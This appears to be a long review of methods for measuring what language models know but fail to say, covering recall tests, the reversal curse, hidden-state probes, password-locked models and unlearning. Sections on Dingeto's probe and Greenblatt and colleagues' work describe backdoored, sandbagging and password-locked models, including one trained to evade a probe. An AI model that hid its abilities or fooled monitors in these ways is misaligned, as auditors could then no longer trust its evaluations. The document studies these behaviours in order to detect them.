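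Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious from the text. But a larger model knows more about bands, places and dates, and can use that knowledge to guess better. Turning off thinking doesn't fully prevent this, since some models can combine facts in a single forward pass. A stricter control would use pages about events after the model's training data ends. The model could only get those answers right by guessing or inference, so how often it did would show how many of the "encoded" facts might also be guesses or inferences.

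A correct completion may also show only that the model has memorised a sentence. Calderon and Yona define encoding to include this. The memorised sentence does show that the information is somewhere in the model, but a sentence the model can only reproduce may be much harder for it to use than a fact that appeared in many forms in its training data.

A model may fail both tasks even though it has stored the fact. Calderon and Yona acknowledge that this may be true of some facts in the "inference without encoding" profile.

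The 95–98% figure also covers only facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training. Calderon and Yona list this as a limitation. A model could encode nearly all the facts in WikiProfile but almost none about small local businesses or unpublished research.

### Rare facts

Calderon and Yona conclude that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Researchers have usually said that models recall rare facts poorly because they haven't stored them. To test this explanation, Calderon and Yona compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

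*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* accepts this argument, although it objects to the scoring rules. It reasons that if the strictness of the tests were the whole explanation, the two gaps between popular and rare facts would move together. They wouldn't have to, because nearly every popular fact passes the encoding test, which leaves little room for a gap on that test.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each fact has a single strength in memory, and the knowledge questions just require more strength than the encoding tasks. Let the strengths of popular and rare facts follow normal distributions with the same spread, with the average for rare facts 0.85 standard deviations lower. Put the pass marks for encoding and knowledge at 2.5 and 1.05 standard deviations below the popular average. The results are close to those of Gemini 3 Pro:

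| | Popular, predicted | Popular, measured | Rare, predicted | Rare, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.4% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Encoded and directly known | 85.3% | 84.2% | 57.9% | 59.8% |

Fitting four results with three adjustable numbers is weak evidence that memory works this way, but it shows that a separate problem with retrieval isn't needed to explain the pattern. When the model fails to recall a rare fact, it may have stored that fact weakly, in which case more training text about it could help. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* advises against adding such text.

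Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them. However, the model had only 15.4 points left to gain on popular facts. Thinking recovered about 73% of the popular facts that the model had failed to recall directly and about 55% of the rare ones.

### The reversal curse

The reverse questions test a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). A model trained on sentences like "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that has learned this sentence may describe Barrington correctly but be unable to name the film's director. Because the people were invented,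 the model couldn't have read the same fact in the opposite order elsewhere.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, which they attribute to the uneven frequency of words and facts in ordinary text. As a remedy, they train on each text a second time with its words in reverse order but names and other chosen phrases intact.

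Calderon and Yona found that 12 of their 13 models recalled fewer facts from reverse questions than from direct ones. But when the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. The same pattern appeared when the researchers included facts that the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

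Recognition means picking the right answer from several options, and recall means producing it without them. Calderon and Yona argue that a model with no link from B to A should fail at both. Since the models can recognise the answer, Calderon and Yona consider the reversal curse a problem of recall.

But a model may not need the reverse link, from Paterson to his band, to recognise the answer. The multiple-choice question about the band offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Because "Love and Money" is in the prompt, the model can pick it using the link it learned in the original direction, from the band to its bassist. The multiple-choice result is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact in some form, but weaker evidence that it has stored the reverse link.

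The options can also make the question easier. This question mentions Friends Again as the musicians' former band, so a model can rule out that option without knowing anything about Paterson. Reverse questions sometimes need extra details to have only one answer, and those details can help too. One asks which film "directed by Paola Cortellesi" premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model could pick the right film by knowing who directed it, without knowing where it premiered.

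*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split between recall and recognition after a model was fine-tuned on example replies. The share of open-ended trivia answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation here because the model could produce many of the lost answers before fine-tuning.

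They also fed the model the correct answers and checked how highly it ranked each token. The first token of the correct answer was the model's top choice almost as often as before. So some of the lost answers may have gone wrong after the first token, or failed to match only because the model phrased them differently.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model encodes but doesn't directly know. It recovers a much smaller share of the facts a model doesn't encode. Calderon and Yona give this share as 5–15% in their summary, and as both 5–15% and 5–20% in the paper. The wider range fits their detailed results better, since GPT-5 mini recovers about 19%. For the best models, this share is calculated from very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro leaves only about 40 facts unencoded, and thinking recovers about six of them.

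Calderon and Yona consider three explanations. Thinking might just make the model's guesses more varied, it might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model recall the fact itself, through effects such as the priming described earlier.

To test the first explanation, they looked at how consistently the models were right. More varied answers could raise the number of questions a model gets right at least once in eight tries, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. Both numbers rose with thinking for most of the models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think, the first number rose and the second fell. This suggests the benefit may depend on training, although the models differ in other ways too.

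Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and Yona describe how a model might work out that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club by recalling that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. A model that reasons this way every time would be consistently right without having stored the fact. They argue that recall is the simpler explanation, because each fact is a single link and needs no deduction. But a model that hasn't stored such a fact may still deduce it.

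They see the higher recovery rate for encoded facts as evidence of recall, but acknowledge that inference could produce some of the difference, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The scoring rules also add to the difference. GPT-5 already passes one pair of questions for nearly four fifths of the encoded facts it doesn't directly know, so thinking often only has to correct its answers to the other pair. The model probably starts further from passing on facts it doesn't encode.

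### Giving the model the first token of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller cue than a passage of text: the first token of the correct answer. They prefilled the model's reply with this token and let the model continue. If the answer is Bobby Paterson, the cue might be "Bobby". They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions, excluding one-token answers. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so the gain depends on the token being correct.

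Unlike the passages in WikiProfile, this cue contains part of the answer. A model told that a bassist is called Bobby has fewer names to choose from and might guess the surname. Sok and colleagues therefore don't treat a corrected answer as proof that the model had encoded the fact. They found that the models could also reach most of the corrected answers by reasoning, without the cue. They take this as a sign of encoding, but the models may have inferred the answers rather than recalled them.

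A better control compares the correct first token with a wrong one that fits the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. The models continued more confidently from the correct token, which a general preference for plausible names wouldn't explain.

The cue was also more likely to fix an error when the model had given the right first token a high probability. It corrected about two thirds of the errors where that token ranked second to fifth, but fewer than a third of those where the token ranked below the top thousand. First-token probabilities can therefore contain information about an answer that the model doesn't give. But this information is hard to use without the answer key. When Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters, accuracy improved little because the models still ranked their own wrong starts higher.

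## Reading knowledge from a model's internal states

The methods described so far judge a model by its output, either the text it writes or the probabilities it gives to tokens. Anyone with the model's weights can also examine its hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these vectors, such as whether an answer is correct. If a probe picks out the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong, the model may have stored the fact without being able to produce it.

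### How a probe works

To build a probe for correct answers, a researcher feeds the model a question followed by a proposed answer, and saves the hidden state at the answer's last token in one layer. In Llama 3 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. After collecting hidden states for a few thousand answers already marked right or wrong, the researcher fits a formula that turns each state $h$ into a probability:

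$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher usually trains one probe per layer, keeps the best, and tests it on new questions.

### Ranking answers by probe and by output

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to measure what they call hidden knowledge, which is knowledge that shows up in a model's hidden states but not in its output probabilities. (Gekhman also led the later work on reasoning and recall in *Thinking to Recall*.) They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

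$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

The definition works with any way of scoring answers, so it allows a direct comparison between a probe and the output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with three scores based on output:

- the probability of generating the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
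- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it, known as P(True)

P(True) is a form of first-token scoring because the model reads a proposed answer and the tester compares the model's probabilities for "A" (correct) and "B" (incorrect).

One question in the study asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers got these scores:

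| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When answers are scored by the probability of generating them, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores lowest of all, so three pairs are ranked correctly and $K = 3/8$. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, because "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" and a tie doesn't count. The probe ranks all eight correctly. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so a perfect $K$ means only that the correct answers scored higher than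 the wrong ones, not that their probabilities were high.

The full study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions used the same four EntityQuestions templates as *Thinking to Recall*, about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another model judge whether each was correct, and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one the model had also generated. Because both answers in a pair were to the same question, the probe had to learn to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones rather than easy questions from hard ones.

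The probe had a higher average $K$ than any of the output scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, and Llama's gap was small largely because its P(True) did well.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. On 9% of all questions, the model never generated the reference answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. Luck is an unlikely explanation for many of these cases. Judging by the paper's totals, a typical question about a spouse had over 200 different candidates, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 0.5% of the time. Luck matters more for questions with few candidates, like the one about the Volvo.

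The prompts told the models to reply with just the answer, so "never generated" applies only to direct answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, reasoning recovered answers that direct sampling had missed, so it might also recover some of the 9%.

### Recognising the right option

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies probing to models that hide what they know. The idea comes from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among made-up ones and looks for a stronger physical reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and looks for the option whose hidden state most resembles that of a correct answer.

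The first step is to find the direction in which correct options differ from wrong ones. Take a set $Q$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. If $x_{q,j}$ is the hidden state at the last token of option $j$, $c$ is the correct option and $k$ is the number of options, the direction is

$$w = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j} \right)$$

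On a new question, the probe picks the option with the highest value of $x_{q,j} \cdot w$. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and correct options differed from the average wrong option by (2, −1). An option with the state (2, 1) would score $2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 3$, and one with the state (1, 3) would score $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 3 = -1$. The probe would pick the first.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer contrary to what they knew. On questions the models knew, the probe still found the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model. On questions they didn't know, accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing. A question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly under every rotation of its options, which rules out most lucky guesses.

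The probe may therefore also detect which option the model would choose if it answered honestly, whether or not that option is true. That is enough for finding hidden answers, but because the option may be false, "recognises as correct" is a safer description than "knows".

Dingeto then tested versions of Gemma 2 9B that training had changed in different ways:

| Change to the model | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy on unknown questions |
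|---|---|---|
| Answers wrongly unless a trigger appears | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Imitates a weaker model unless a trigger appears | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Answers properly only with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit breaking, a training method meant to block harmful output | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for concealment, but that range leaves out the model that imitates a weaker one. The probe still did much better on all four concealing models than on the unlearned one, where its accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions.

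An auditor could use the same scores to flag a model that recognises one option but outputs another. On the password-locked model, the probe distinguished answers the model was hiding from answers it didn't know with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that used only the model's outputs scored 0.85, and the two together scored 0.93. The probe had a larger advantage when the model gave its false answers confidently. In a separate test on Gemma 2, the output-only detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as confidence rose, while the probe's stayed near 0.95.

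### Why a probe's failure doesn't prove erasure

After unlearning, the probe finds about as much as it does for questions the model never knew. Dingeto treats this as evidence that the knowledge is gone. But his definition of erasure requires only that no prompt, password or trigger recovers the knowledge, so it could still be in the model. He accepts that brief fine-tuning can restore some of it.

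The unlearning method also interferes with what the probe measures, because it redirects the same internal representations of the targeted subject that the probe reads. When Dingeto used the method to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, the probe's accuracy on biology also fell, from 0.91 to 0.68. Biology was still readable, as he says, but the drop in an untargeted subject suggests that unlearning can disrupt the signal more widely than intended.

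The clearest counterexample is a model Dingeto trained to evade the probe. With its trigger, this model answered 71% of questions correctly. Without the trigger, it answered wrongly and the probe's accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.31 on unknown questions. More complex probes did no better. The model had kept the ability, but every probe gave the result Dingeto would expect if the ability had been erased.

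A probe can also fail because of its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where a model complies with its instructions. In those cases, a probe can't distinguish the true answer from the answer the instructions call for. It may learn to track the instructed answer and then fail in a new setting, even though another linear classifier could recover the truth from the same hidden states.

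### Learning from the labels

A successful probe has problems of its own. It trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading something the model had worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. In a test of whether hidden states contain parts of speech, for example, they would also give every word a random label and train a second probe to predict it. The random labels mean nothing, so the second probe has to memorise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives the resulting measure as

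$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech about as accurately.

The random-label control isn't perfect either. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% with random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Random labels may not isolate what the probe learns, because hidden states also identify each word, which can help the probe memorise that word's label.

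*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to the shortcut that seems most likely. It uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will produce a right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes for the layers in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the scale where 0.5 is chance.

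Dingeto found a different shortcut. On questions with two options, a probe can find the right answer by detecting the model's false answer and choosing the other one. One such probe scored 0.985 but dropped to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. The main method passed the same test, which is good evidence that the method doesn't just reverse the model's answer.

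In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the tested facts from its training labels. For example, learning one musician's record label doesn't reveal another's. The probe could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like.

### Plausible answers and familiar subjects

In *Inside-Out*, every correct answer in the probe's training data matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The probe may therefore have learned to prefer names in the dataset's style. The reference answers added to the test were in that style too. This preference can't easily explain why the probe ranked a reference answer first among 200 candidates, since many of the others must also be well-formed names, but it could account for part of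 the gap.

One way to find out is to train another probe without the question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, did something similar with logic problems. Their probe read the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as it judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96. Without the premises, a probe still scored 0.82. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone.

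The probe without premises scored 0.93 when Villuri and colleagues made the invalid conclusions by negating valid ones, but only 0.59 when they swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. The probe with premises scored 0.92 on the swapped conclusions, so the model must have compared those conclusions with the premises. Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. The wrong claims gave the true end points of other paths, so no claim looked more plausible than another, and a probe without the path scored exactly 0.50.

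A probe can also detect familiarity rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it comes from a real association between Obama and Chicago. By contrast, a model with no information about a person may name a common city.

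Cheang and colleagues separated these two kinds of error by stopping the model from using its representation of the person and measuring how much its output changed. They classed an error as associated if the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise. For Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token scored 0.93 at distinguishing unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. The probes mostly detected whether the model was recalling something about the person, and were much worse at detecting whether what it recalled was true.

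This limits what a probe can show about a single answer. Ranking candidate answers to the same question, as in *Inside-Out*, helps because the subject stays the same, but a candidate could still rank first because the model strongly associates it with the subject. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which uses truth probes on models playing a character, acknowledges that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests testing probes on statements that the model couldn't have learned. A good probe should classify them as neither true nor false.

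Another control replaces the model's hidden states with those of a different model. If a probe on Llama's states predicts Qwen's mistakes as well as a probe on Qwen's own states does, it is probably detecting which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that probes on other models' states usually did about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, which could hide a real difference between the probes. On questions that only one model got right, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. Some of the signal for facts therefore seems to be specific to the model.

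### Information already in the output

A probe may find only information that the tester could also get from the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues' small model answered YES to all 1,200 of their main logic problems. Half of the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was 50%. But its YES logit usually exceeded its NO logit by more when the conclusion was valid, and this difference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.89.

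The model answers YES whenever the difference is above zero. If valid conclusions typically had a difference of 4 and invalid ones a difference of 2, it would say YES to both, but a cutoff of 3 would separate them. Villuri and colleagues chose a cutoff using some of the problems and tested it on others with a different logical structure. The best cutoff was about 2.9, and it raised accuracy to 81%. These are their results for three sizes of Qwen3:

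| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with the new cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Separation by the YES–NO difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Separation by the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers scored worse than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. For the two larger models, the probe added almost nothing to the output probabilities. When the smallest model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the 89.8% the probe achieved on its direct answers.

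Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from artificial logic and grid problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters. A shifted cutoff also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score doesn't change which one ranks first, so $K$ stays the same. P(True) is close to the YES–NO difference, and the probe still beat it.

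*Inside-Out* counts knowledge as hidden only if the probe beats every possible score based on the output, but the researchers tested only three such scores. The probe also learned from 2,000 questions, while the prompt for P(True) contained no solved examples, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

When a model writes longer answers, the visible text can be enough to predict whether they are correct. Villuri and colleagues tested this on conclusions that models wrote themselves. For the 4B model, ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, gave a score of 0.95 under strict grading, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text itself.

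### Whether the model can use the information

Information in a hidden state may have no effect on what the model does next. Researchers test for an effect with causal interventions, in which they change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Steering, for example, adds a chosen direction to the state while the model runs.

When Dingeto added his recognition direction to the hidden states of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction associated with the option's letter had no effect, so a push towards that letter doesn't fully explain the result. The recognition direction can therefore influence the answer, though it usually didn't. Removing the direction did not show that the model depends on it.

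A failed steering test is harder to interpret, because the best direction for detecting something usually isn't the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions given by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states for, say, true and false statements, $\Sigma$ describes how much the states vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot for other reasons, which helps a probe. When $\lambda$ is very large, the formula reduces to the direction of $\Delta\mu$.

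Tests on three models compared the best directions for steering and probing, using truthfulness and sentiment as concepts. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference between averages than the best probing direction was. If steering with a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the information in another form. Dingeto's direction is a difference between averages, the kind that tends to steer well.

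*Inside-Out* tests whether the probe's information is useful, though it includes no causal intervention. Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose the best of 1,000 sampled answers to each question. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% when they chose the answer with the highest output probability. The probe's accuracy rose to 32.0% when they added the reference answer to the candidates, which requires already knowing the answer. The additional correct choices are some evidence that the model has encoded those facts, but no method in the study got the model to produce them.

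## Capabilities that training has suppressed or removed

When an ordinary model answers a question incorrectly, researchers can't be certain whether it has the knowledge to answer, so they can't check whether a probe or sampling method gives the right result. They therefore test these methods on models whose history they know. They can train one model to hide a skill it is known to have, leave a subject out of another model's training data, and see whether a method distinguishes the hidden skill from the missing knowledge.

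### Models locked with a password

A password-locked model does a task well only when a certain password appears in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by fine-tuning them on pairs of a problem $x$ and an answer:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

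Here $y_{\text{weak}}$ is an answer from a much weaker model and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good one. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to answer like the far weaker Pythia-1B unless the password was present. The researchers then tried to recover its real ability without the password.

In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on typical prompts, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt gets the model to do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, so a request to translate French like a professional counts, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary doesn't. "Possesses" is narrower than "latent" because it excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out.

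The tests covered programming, competition maths, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU. On the first three, which call for long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Recovering it on MMLU, which the models answered without a chain of thought, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

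The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on examples from Llama 7B raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level, but often left them far below their performance with the password, no matter how many examples the researchers used. A tester who fine-tunes a model on mediocre answers may therefore underestimate what it can do.

Fine-tuning on examples of one kind of locked problem usually unlocked other kinds too, often even when each kind had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

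A tester who has no good examples but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes, provided the locked model was sometimes right to begin with. It worked less well on maths, because a model imitating Pythia-1B gave too few correct answers to reward. A model locked into producing random tokens didn't recover at all.

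These locks may be unusually easy to undo. The researchers first trained the models to be good at the tasks, which probably left the hidden skill easy to recover, and then added the locks by fine-tuning, which often changes a model only superficially. To test whether fine-tuning made the locks weaker, they trained small transformers from scratch with the lock in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount. None of the locked models were trained to resist fine-tuning.

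### Three readouts of unlearned models

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specified knowledge from a model. Researchers often test whether it worked with multiple-choice questions, such as those in WMDP, a benchmark of fairly harmless questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. If accuracy on these four-option questions falls to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while scores on other subjects stay about the same, the unlearning appears to have worked.

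In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared several readouts on the same unlearned models. Their main examples were two versions of Zephyr-7B, one unlearned with RMU and the other with ELM. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% on the biology part of WMDP. RMU disrupts a model's internal vectors on the targeted subject and is meant to preserve them elsewhere.

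| | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that begin with a valid letter | 37% | about 90% |
| Accuracy of those replies | 39% | about 30% |
| Output accuracy, with other replies scored as guesses | about 30% | about 30% |
| First-token accuracy | 30% | about 30% |

The RMU model's output accuracy would be only 14% if invalid replies counted as wrong. This is well below what guessing would achieve, so it reflects the format of the replies more than the model's knowledge.

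On the questions where the RMU model didn't give a valid letter, first-token scoring was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The letter probabilities therefore didn't reveal knowledge that was missing from the invalid replies. Jang and colleagues take the 39% as support for the idea that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge in the output, but a simpler explanation is that RMU affected some questions less than others.

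Jang and colleagues found that output accuracy and first-token accuracy rose and fell together across the methods and prompts they tested. They conclude that the format of the answers wasn't masking knowledge in the models. However, they also took the output from the first token, and counted it as valid only if it was a letter. When the most probable token is a letter, the two measures give the same answer almost by definition, so their agreement is weak evidence for the conclusion. Neither measure let the models reason before answering.

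Probes found no meaningful information in the RMU model at any layer. For the ELM model, some rephrased prompts recovered much of the knowledge and produced high accuracy on all three readouts (output, first-token and probe). So low scores on those readouts with the original questions didn't show that the knowledge was gone.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), an earlier study of RMU and another method, had already found similar evidence. Solved examples or simple rewording could raise accuracy more than tenfold. A rise that large is possible only from a starting accuracy below 10%, and guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, so the rise would partly reflect the models giving usable answers again. Training on unrelated data also restored almost all of the models' original performance. This result is harder to explain by format alone, and such data can't have taught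 the models the removed facts.

### When the right answer becomes more likely but the solutions get worse

Letter probabilities can miss knowledge that a model still has. Answer probabilities can also fail to show that a model has lost a skill. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, tried to remove some of the mathematical skill of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after it had been trained with reinforcement learning. They used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the example solutions less likely. One version changed all the model's weights, and a restricted version changed only 96 of its 112 attention matrices.

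They then measured how many of 150 targeted competition problems the model solved, and how the log-probabilities of the written solution and of the final answer had changed, averaged over tokens:

| | Restricted update | Full update |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (45 before) | 37 | 22 |
| Change for the written solution, per token | −0.012 | −0.143 |
| Change for the final answer, per token | +0.078 | +0.975 |

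After either update, the model solved fewer problems but gave the correct final answer a higher probability. The full update made a typical answer token about 2.7 times as likely ($e^{0.975} \approx 2.7$) but halved the number of problems solved. A tester who measured only the correct answer's probability would have concluded that the model had improved.

Over a 200-token solution, the drop of 0.012 per token lowers the total log-probability by about 2.3, which makes that exact solution roughly a tenth as likely. The model's accuracy falls much less, because it can still reach the answer by other routes. The final answer is only a few tokens long, and if the tester scores it after a complete written solution, the model mostly has to copy the conclusion.

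With the restricted update, the model lost eight problems and gained none. In all eight, the solution became less likely while the final answer stayed at least as likely as before. If gains and losses were equally probable, a split this lopsided would occur with probability $2 \times 0.5^8 \approx 0.008$. The restricted update hardly affected other maths problems, whereas the full update reduced the number solved in another set of 200 from 77 to 56.

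It's less clear that Zhou and colleagues removed what reinforcement learning had added. The model solved 43 of the 150 problems just before that stage and 45 after it, so the restricted update removed more than the stage had added.

### Reaching a removed fact indirectly

A model may fail a direct question about a removed fact but still use that fact to answer another question. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, cite a case in which a model could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent his country is in. They built a benchmark of such multi-hop questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books and used it to test six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

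They measure the effect of unlearning relative to the model's original accuracy:

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

A value of 100% means the model no longer gets any of the questions right, 0% means no change, and a negative value means its accuracy rose. The benchmark has six kinds of multi-hop question. One kind follows a chain of facts, another rules out alternatives, and a third reasons backwards from a consequence that turns out to be false. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

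| Unlearning method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| Subtracting the weight changes linked to the facts | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| Shifting attention away from key words | 5.8% | −16.3% | 71.0% | −43.9% |

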